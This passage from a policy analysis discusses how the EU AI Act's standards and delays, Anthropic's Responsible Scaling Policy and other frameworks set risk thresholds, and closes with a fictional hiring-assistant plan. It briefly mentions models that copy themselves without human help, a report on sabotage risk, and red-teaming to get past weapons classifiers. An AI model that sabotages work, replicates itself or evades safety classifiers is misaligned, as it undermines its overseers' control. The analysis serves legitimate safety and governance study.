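| October 2026 | The EU lists the first harmonised standard, on quality management |
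| 2 December 2027 | New start of the rules for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | New start of the rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. By then, companies that had prepared for the original date had already done most of the work, at an expense that companies betting on a delay had avoided.

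The first standard to appear, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Quality management concerns a company's processes, such as who approves a change and what records the company keeps. A developer could follow the standard closely and still not know whether a loan system that wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten is accurate enough.

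The other standards were still in development in October. The Commission had not yet asked for standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead, but developers who follow the code do not get the presumption of compliance.

### Whether standards should contain thresholds

The people writing the remaining standards can either give a figure for "appropriate", such as a maximum error rate, or tell each company how to choose a measure, set its own threshold and record its reasons.

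The best argument for giving a figure is that a company that sets its own threshold can choose one it already meets. If following the standard also brings a presumption of compliance, an authority that thinks the threshold is too low has to challenge the company's reasoning case by case, which is a much harder job than the one New York's agency struggled with. A figure also saves small companies from having to work out and defend their own, and it lets a bank compare two suppliers on the same terms.

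The main argument against setting a single figure in the Act is that it covers too many uses for one figure to suit them all. If 2% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, a system that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, so it would pass a 95% accuracy threshold while catching no fraud. A tool that predicts applicants' job performance might never reach 95%, because performance depends on events that nobody can know in advance. Replacing accuracy with a better measure helps with the fraud system but does not produce a number that suits both.

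Thresholds for bias raise a further difficulty because fairness measures conflict when groups have different base rates. A standard that required equal selection rates, or equal miss rates, would settle a moral question for every employer and lender that follows it. Technical committees are an odd place to settle it, since they are unelected and outsiders find their work hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for its own institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are developed. A committee that decides how much bias is acceptable needs much more public scrutiny than one that decides only how to document a test.

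A wrong threshold might also last a long time. More than three years after the Commission's request, only one standard was ready. Revising a figure that thousands of companies had built their products around would probably be no quicker.

These objections apply more to general thresholds than to thresholds for a single use. The Digital Omnibus directs the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and existing product laws. A committee that covers only one type of medical device knows what the device is for, how its errors affect patients, and how well doctors manage without it, so it could set a defensible maximum error rate. Hiring and lending have no existing product law, so someone would have to establish the same kinds of facts before setting thresholds there.

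General standards could still specify exactly how to measure. New York's experience suggests that this is harder than it looks, since auditors could not agree on which comparison group to divide by. A standard could set the comparison group, the treatment of missing data and the cut-off, and require companies to publish the result, without deciding which results are acceptable. Authorities would then have comparable figures when considering a threshold.

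### The case for the delay and the case against it

The EU gave mostly practical reasons for moving the August 2026 date. According to the Digital Omnibus, standards, alternative guidance and national authorities were all late, which had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and keeping the date risked raising costs further. The regulation also treats timely standards and guidance as a way to stop member states from interpreting the rules differently.

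This argument is reasonable for duties that depend on an undefined level. A lender cannot know whether its system is appropriately accurate if nobody has defined the term. It may spend heavily on a test that the authority later rejects, or withdraw a useful product to be safe. Large companies can afford lawyers to reduce this uncertainty, so the burden falls hardest on small ones. Where a country had not yet set up its authority, nobody would have been checking compliance. In New York, a lack of checking meant that many employers may have felt free to disregard a law.

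The EU postponed all its requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that don't depend on a numerical threshold, such as keeping records, writing technical documentation and arranging human oversight. Standards would help with these too, but a company can log its system's decisions without knowing what error rate is acceptable. The EU could have started these process duties in 2026 and postponed only those that needed a threshold. It would then have had more than a year of records from real systems to help it set those thresholds.

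The delay can also exempt some systems from the rules after it ends. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A loan-scoring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can escape requirements it would have faced under the original timetable. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including some that would improve the system. Applicants refused by such a system may lack the Act's protection well after December 2027, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

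The extra time may also not be enough. The new dates are fixed, and under the regulation the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time". The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines. If they miss the next one, the EU will again have to choose between applying unclear duties and postponing them. Companies that remember July 2026 may wait for its decision before spending anything.

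Some measures in the Digital Omnibus could make the time useful. It lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Many of New York's ratios were uninterpretable because this kind of data was missing, although companies will still need people to provide it. The regulation also keeps a safeguard that New York lacks. A company that decides its system is not high-risk, despite having a listed use, must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A company could still make a self-serving judgement, but inspectors would have a record of it and know where to look.

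The EU did go ahead with some ethical rules. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, citing the victims' dignity and autonomy among its reasons. Legislators did not need to measure dignity to name a practice that clearly violates it. They also required companies whose systems could foreseeably produce such images to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Courts will have to decide what is adequate, just as they would have had to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. But people largely agree about what the ban is meant to prevent, while they still disagree about how many mistakes a hiring or lending system may make and whom those mistakes may affect.

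## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic set hard targets for itself in September 2023, before any law required them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The company has revised the policy eight times. Of the two largest revisions, the first made its promises less precise and the second made them less binding. Anthropic published its reasons each time, so the policy's history is a useful record of what can happen to targets a company sets early. Most of the evidence, however, comes from the company itself.

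### The 2023 design

Anthropic's policy began as a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have stricter safeguards against its misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

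A capability threshold, unlike a bank's target of 80% understanding, determines when a company must meet a target. The target is the set of safeguards, so reaching the threshold is not a failure.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models at least every three months, and sooner if "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in method. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute and still be below the threshold. Since the next test was due after fourfold growth, the model would still have room to grow 1.5-fold when the company tested again.

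Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected the safeguards at those levels to be too difficult for one company, and had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

The promise to pause also had an exception, which widened over time, according to a footnote in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

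### Fewer numbers in 2024

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had kept to the policy and reported four lapses, all of which it considered low-risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some tests without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which can make a model look less capable than it is. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, because it had no method that could predict a buffer with confidence.

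The October 2024 version dropped the buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests chosen in advance. The interval between full assessments also increased from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests.

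Anthropic also decided that it had put one threshold in the wrong place. Its 2023 policy required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had chosen this threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. In 2024, 13 months later, it thought that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. If a model had reached the threshold before the change, Anthropic would have had to pause or build safeguards that it later thought unnecessary.

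SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, criticised the 2024 version as a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which left outsiders to trust the company's judgement. The criticism is weak on the buffer, because a number that nobody could measure would have given outsiders false confidence. It is stronger on the safeguards, because Anthropic replaced detailed ASL-3 requirements with a general standard even though an auditor can check a list of security controls without relying on the science of model evaluation.

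A company that sets its own targets can change them just before they apply. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders exempted were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers mostly did not depend on theft. It may have been right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a requirement it could not meet.

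### What the thresholds achieved

Anthropic says the policy made it build stronger safeguards. To meet ASL-3, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It found the cost reasonable. Anthropic also had commercial and legal reasons to build such filters, so the policy may not be the only reason it did. Still, the company had committed to meeting a standard before it had developed the technology to do so.

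OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and by March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic. Governments were also asking companies for such policies, including at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so Anthropic's example was only one of the causes.

The thresholds were less successful at showing when a model had become dangerous. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because knowing about biology is different from being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

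A threshold for automated research caused similar trouble. Until February 2026, the policy required a written case about the risks of any model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. That month the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

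### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much stronger security for more capable models but does not promise to provide it alone. It also dropped the general commitment to pause.

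| | 2023 | October 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic judges capability | Tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold buffer | A written case that the model is far enough from the threshold | An overall analysis in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safeguards for the next level | A detailed list | A general standard | Company plans, plus stronger recommendations for the industry |
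| If the safeguards are not ready | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless a competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. And a single company might be unable to afford, or even build, the safeguards that the higher levels would need. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its own highest security standard for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

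Williams and Freund consider competition the main explanation. If one company pauses and the others don't, it falls behind and the least careful companies set the pace. They largely accept this argument but point out that it also obliges Anthropic to push harder for regulation that would bind every company. They also report Anthropic's admission that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

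They first reacted negatively to the rewrite because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after studying the new reports and goals, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Their main remaining worry is that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more information in return.

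Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with no penalty for missing them. The company grades its own progress. Some goals are easy to meet because they concern only the company's own actions. One goal, for instance, was to launch planned security research projects, and the company reported in April 2026 that it had done so.

A more demanding goal was for Anthropic to develop an internal method of finding ways past its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. The comparison makes this a meaningful outcome measure, but the goal left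 Anthropic to judge in its own report whether it had succeeded.

### A threshold that was hard to define

The rewrite also replaced the two thresholds for automated AI research with one, close to the higher of the two. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since then. Under the February version, a model would cross the threshold by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling the rate at which models improve.

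The July version, which was still current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is AI progress that reaches, or seems likely to reach, twice the rate expected without much help from AI, as long as it is also twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

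Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). But suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, and AI tools kept it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but the threshold would not be met, because progress was no faster overall than before. Anthropic made this explicit in July and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

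Outside reviewers have found the measurements difficult too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and said the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how the model was used, and METR thought its sample size and question wording made it nearly useless for judging the overall risk.

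In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, as Nicholas Zinner describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in either figure, so the measurement could not show whether the models had crossed the threshold.

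On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner argues that expectations matter because by the time benchmark results show faster progress, the research that caused it is over. A threshold based on forecasts can give earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors.

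Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do when a model crosses the threshold, such as keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats. Anthropic must delay such a model only if the company clearly leads the field, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

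Anthropic has slowed down anyway. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it for research on improving later models.

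These steps are evidence that a company may make a real sacrifice without a hard target. But the company decides when to stop, and nobody outside it could have demanded the delay. Someone with access to the company's records can at least verify the 14-day wait easily, because the check doesn't require estimating how dangerous the model is.

Anthropic's wish to lead the field may also add to the competition that makes pausing difficult. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, but accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this influence doesn't justify the acceleration if even the leader's practices are inadequate, as he believes they are.

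### Starting from the acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues want companies to start one step earlier than Anthropic did, by deciding how much risk is too much. Companies would then use that level to help set capability thresholds. For now, they would base most decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to test than risk estimates, and rely more on the estimates as those improve.

As a simplified example, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a certain disaster, and it expects 20 groups a year to try to cause one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 200,000. If the real number of groups is 200, the limit falls to one in two million. No test of a model could detect such small differences, so the company has to choose something it can test, such as whether the model can guide a person with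 basic training through the hardest step.

Anthropic's policy aims to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" but gives no figure. A figure might have helped the company explain why it set each threshold where it did, and notice sooner that the one for self-copying models was too low. It would also have given critics something to compare with later versions of the policy, though it would not have made the biology tests clearer.

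Aviation shows what a company would need before it could rely on the risk figure directly. Regulators started from accident records when they set the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. European regulators explain in their guidance that aircraft had historically had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. To do no worse, a new design could have one such accident per ten million hours. For convenience, regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 faults that could each cause a disaster, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

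Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft has three pumps that fail independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that stops all three pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the chance rises to about one in 100,000. Engineers can look for such causes because airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, keep maintenance records and report accidents.

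AI companies have little of this evidence. They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a starting rate. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while an AI model may be replaced within months, before anyone has finished studying it. AI safeguards are also less independent of one another than pumps are, because an attacker who gets past a classifier can use what they learn to get past the next safeguard. A company could still collect better data on failures that happen often, such as successful attempts to get around a classifier, but using those data to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened would be much harder.

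### Too early or too expensive

Anthropic set some of its thresholds too early. It could not measure the sixfold buffer, and it put the threshold for self-copying models in the wrong place. But it corrected both mistakes within about a year, and neither seems to have done much harm. It found them by trying to apply the policy, which supports the view that using a target is a quick way to find its faults.

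Immature tests do not explain what happened to the promise to pause. Anthropic was also unsure in 2025 whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it adopted the safeguards as a precaution because the burden was manageable. Perfect tests would not have removed the later problem, since they would only have shown exactly when Anthropic was required to have safeguards that it could not build alone. Anthropic therefore seems to have tolerated uncertainty while the safeguards were manageable, but much less so once they threatened its position.

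If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can lead to a pause, a company has a reason to keep finding the evidence ambiguous, and this may also have affected how certain Anthropic was willing to be. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research only after it had removed the pause. This is consistent with the pause having discouraged such declarations, although Anthropic's models had also become much more capable by then.

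## Deciding what to set now and what to postpone

Anthropic gave up one target because the company could not measure it and another mainly because of the cost. Since targets can fail for different reasons, a company should decide separately for each property whether to set a target now.

### Five questions about each property

Five questions help with that decision:

1. Do people agree on what the property means for this use, even if they disagree about it in general?
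2. Has a measure of the property passed its checks for reliability and validity?
3. Can anyone justify a threshold? That the company already meets it is a poor reason.
4. How easily could someone improve the number without improving anything that matters?
5. What harm will delay do, and to whom?

Energy use in refrigerators does well on the first three. US law limits how many kilowatt-hours a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives this as an example of regulation in a mature field. The rules and test procedures took decades to develop. Fairness in AI does worse, as the paper counts more than 70 measures to choose from.

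Thresholds are often the hardest part to justify, because the acceptable level depends on the use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but its *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves acceptable levels of risk to laws, industries and individual organisations. It does recommend comparing a system that takes over human work with the people who did that work. That comparison can supply a minimum. For example, a hiring tool should treat applicants at least as fairly as the recruiters it replaces.

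The answers to the first four questions point to one of four options.

| What the company knows | Option |
|---|---|
| People agree on the meaning, a measure has passed its checks, someone can justify a threshold, and the number is hard to game | Hard target |
| People agree on the meaning and a measure has passed its checks, but nobody can justify a threshold or a penalty would invite gaming | Published score without a threshold |
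| No outcome measure is good enough, but people know which steps reduce the harm | Process target |
| People disagree about the meaning, or do not know which steps would help | Qualitative review, with a date for deciding again |

A published score postpones the threshold and the penalty but not the measurement, while a qualitative review postpones all three.

A company may need to depart from the table if delay would cause harm. If a system is already causing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe, NIST advises stopping its development and use until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is necessarily low or high, so a company can't treat the lack of a good measure as permission to release a system. If delay does little harm, the company can wait longer for a better measure.

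The choice also depends on who is setting the target. Allison-Hope and colleagues recommend that laws mostly require general processes, such as risk assessment, and that voluntary industry standards deal with specific problems, because standards are easier to update. They point out that the EU drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent. But the EU's trouble with its technical standards suggests that voluntary standards can be slow too. Four of the five contributors worked on the paper while at Google, and a large AI company has an interest in keeping specific limits out of the law.

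### Tools for the meantime

People can easily forget a property that has no number. NIST's *Measure*, part of an online playbook, suggests that organisations document which risks they will not or cannot measure, and why. They should also record which measures they considered but did not use, so that anyone who revisits the decision later does not have to start again.

Suppose a hiring tool's application form is hard to use with a screen reader, and some blind applicants give up. The tool never assesses them, so they do not appear in its error rates. The company could record the problem as an unmeasured risk, count unfinished forms, and ask blind people to try the form.

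NIST suggests several other ways to track such risks. An organisation can let people challenge faulty outputs, pay outsiders who find faults, and consult people the system may affect. It should also decide who is responsible for the tracking. Some of this work produces useful numbers, such as how many people appeal, how many succeed, and how many know they can appeal. The last number helps show whether a company gets few appeals because its system is good or because applicants have never heard of the appeals process.

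A company also needs to know whether it can put a target into practice. Microsoft designed its maturity model partly to help organisations see what they lack. The model has 24 dimensions, such as leadership, software tools and the measurement of risks, each with five levels. A team at the lowest level of risk measurement looks only at general performance, such as accuracy. At the fourth level it has a documented plan that combines numbers with qualitative assessment, and at the fifth it also works with members of the groups the system may harm.

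Microsoft built the model from interviews and focus groups with 90 specialists and practitioners, many of them its own employees. It offers the model as a map and advises against using it to punish anyone or to calculate an overall score. The dimensions are not equally important, and progress on one often depends on another. A company that ordered its teams to reach an average of level 4 by December might get there by buying software while its leaders continued to ignore the results.

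In the leadership dimension of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model, performance indicators for responsible AI appear only at the top two levels, alongside serious investment in training and governance. This offers some support for building a company's abilities before setting targets for its staff. However, the model describes an ideal. Microsoft had not piloted it when it published the document in 2023, and nobody had shown that companies following this order do better. The participants in Microsoft's research also considered collaboration across disciplines the main driver of maturity, and Microsoft says such work is hard to quantify and often goes unnoticed.

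A company setting process targets could start with *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which draws 11 process measures for accountability from 64 academic papers and other publications. Five concern responsibility, such as whether the company has an AI governance committee and trains its staff. Four concern records and audits, and two concern putting things right when a system fails. The catalogue also lists documents an auditor could ask to see, such as training certificates and incident reports.

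Most of the measures have only yes-or-no answers. Two companies could score 11 out of 11 even if one resolved complaints within a week and the other took a year. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this format can miss the quality of a process, and they had not finished testing the measures with users. The catalogue is therefore better for finding gaps, such as the lack of a way to report incidents, than for comparing companies that have filled them.

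A company can also require its teams to set thresholds but let them choose the numbers. Microsoft (2022) does this in its *Responsible AI Standard*, the internal rules for its product teams. If a system might work less well for some groups, the team must choose measures and set a maximum difference between groups. If the difference exceeds the maximum, the team must reconsider the design, document any factors that justify the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. These fairness rules do not automatically block a release.

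Microsoft (2022) explains in a blog post that the standard records the pattern the company followed to improve its speech-to-text technology. Microsoft had therefore done the work for at least one product before requiring it of others. Waiting in this modest way let the company give teams a procedure without claiming that one threshold would suit every product.

### Whether process targets become box-ticking

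The usual objection to process targets is that people complete the process and forget its purpose. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Larry Marks (2026) describes how this happens in technology risk assessments. Questions become checkboxes, staff collect evidence, managers sign it off, and the organisation gets good at proving that it did an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

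Larry Marks, a consultant, writes from experience and gives no figures for how often this happens. But his account fits what happened in New York, where the city department reviewed employers' audits and missed most of the potential problems. Microsoft similarly warns that teams motivated only by compliance will do the bare minimum.

One reply is that outcome targets may be worse. If nobody has a valid measure of dignity, an outcome target for it would only give people a misleading number to improve. Even a careless process leaves records, and New York's state auditors could show what the department had missed because they could check the same audits. This is a reason to keep process targets, but not to trust them without further checks.

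Better design can reduce the problem. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist", but this will not stop anyone from using them as one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a more practical draft method, in which each organisation builds its tests around its own objectives. Larry Marks would also ask four questions before relying on the results: what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected them, and what it did not test. Staff can't answer these by ticking a box, although they could copy last year's answers.

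A company can check for copied answers by planting, say, 20 known faults in systems awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find only eight, the reviews are not working well, even if the company has met its target of reviewing every system. The company should also look at what happened after each review. Allison-Hope and colleagues argue that a risk process must allow people to reject a product, so a company whose reviews never change or stop anything should ask why.

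### An example plan for a hiring assistant

The following illustrative plan uses a fictional company and fictional figures. The company uses an AI assistant to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. It wants the assistant to make similar errors for different groups, explain rejections well, and respect applicants' dignity.

The company sets a hard target for errors. It has decided that protecting qualified applicants matters most, so it compares how often the assistant rejects them in each group (the miss rate). To decide who counts as qualified, two experienced recruiters independently read a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing names or the assistant's recommendations. The recruiters may have their own biases, so outside assessors reread a tenth of the sample.

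The maximum gap between groups is five percentage points. On the same test, the gap was nine points when recruiters screened applications by hand and four points in a trial of the assistant. Five points is therefore stricter than the old practice and probably achievable. The company also requires a miss rate of no more than 25% in every group. Otherwise it could close the gap by rejecting more qualified people from the group that had been doing better. Microsoft's standard similarly lets teams combine a maximum difference with a minimum level of performance for all groups.

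Chance can still produce a wrong result. Suppose the sample includes 400 qualified people from each of two groups, and the assistant misses 20% of each group. Even then, the measured gap would exceed the five-point limit about 8% of the time. If the true miss rates were 16% and 24%, the assistant would pass about 14% of the time. The company therefore takes a second sample when a result is within two points of the limit, and combines the two samples. For groups with fewer than 400 qualified people, it publishes the figures without applying the limit.

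If a new version of the assistant misses the target, the company does not release it and keeps using the last version that passed. If the company instead returned to manual screening whenever the assistant had a gap of six or seven points, applicants would face the old gap of nine points. The company fixes the assistant for everyone and does not adjust results by group, though in the United States it would still need legal advice.

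The company publishes a score for explanations without setting a threshold. Every quarter, an outside firm asks 300 rejected applicants to name the main reason for the decision and something they could change. In the first survey, 55% can do both, but nobody knows whether 70% is a realistic target. The company therefore gives the team a learning goal with a September deadline, which is to test four ways of explaining a rejection.

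A clear explanation may also be false. If the reason given in a letter is a missing certificate, the company adds the certificate to a copy of the application and runs the assistant again. If the recommendation does not change, the explanation was at best incomplete. The company publishes the share of explanations that pass this check alongside the survey result.

To assess dignity, the company relies on interviews. Each quarter, trained interviewers from outside the recruitment team ask 40 randomly chosen applicants how they were treated during the process. Allison-Hope and colleagues warn that people speak less freely when they expect others to record and scrutinise the discussion. The interviewers therefore keep only anonymous summaries and promise that nothing in them will affect a future application. A panel that includes former applicants reads the summaries and recommends changes,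 and the company must accept each one or explain in writing why not.

If a problem affects 5% of applicants and they all mention it when asked, 40 interviews have an 87% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). For a problem that affects 1%, the chance is 33%, so the company also needs a complaints channel for rare problems. It should not report a quarter in which the interviews found no problems as proof that it respects dignity.

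| Property | Option now | Owner | Next decision | Evidence that would change the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar miss rates | Hard target | Head of recruitment | 1 July 2027 | If the two recruiters often disagree about who is qualified, replace the target with a published score |
| Quality of explanations | Published score | Product manager for the assistant | 1 October 2027 | If the score predicts which applicants can spot a real mistake in their assessment, and tests show what level is achievable, set a threshold. If applicants repeat phrases they do not understand, return to interviews |
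| Dignity | Qualitative review | Head of human resources | 1 January 2028 | If applicants keep objecting to the same practice, ban it or set a process target, such as a reply from a person within five days |

Each owner has the authority to make changes, but someone else does the measuring so that nobody grades their own work. Anthropic, by contrast, grades its own progress on its roadmap goals. The company using the assistant also reviews the plan early if it releases a new version or starts using it for another type of job.

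Missing a date needs to have a consequence too, or the company could postpone each decision indefinitely. Under this plan, if an owner has not decided by the date in the table, the company may not use the assistant for any new type of job until the owner decides. This gives managers who want to expand the assistant's use a reason to finish the review.

The error test takes a lot of staff time. If one applicant in five is qualified, each recruiter must read 2,000 applications per group to find 400 qualified people. At ten minutes per application, that is almost 670 hours per recruiter for two groups. A small employer could not spare that time and would not have enough applicants. It could ask the assistant's supplier for test results on similar jobs, document the gap among its own applicants as a risk it cannot measure, and still interview some of the people the assistant rejects.
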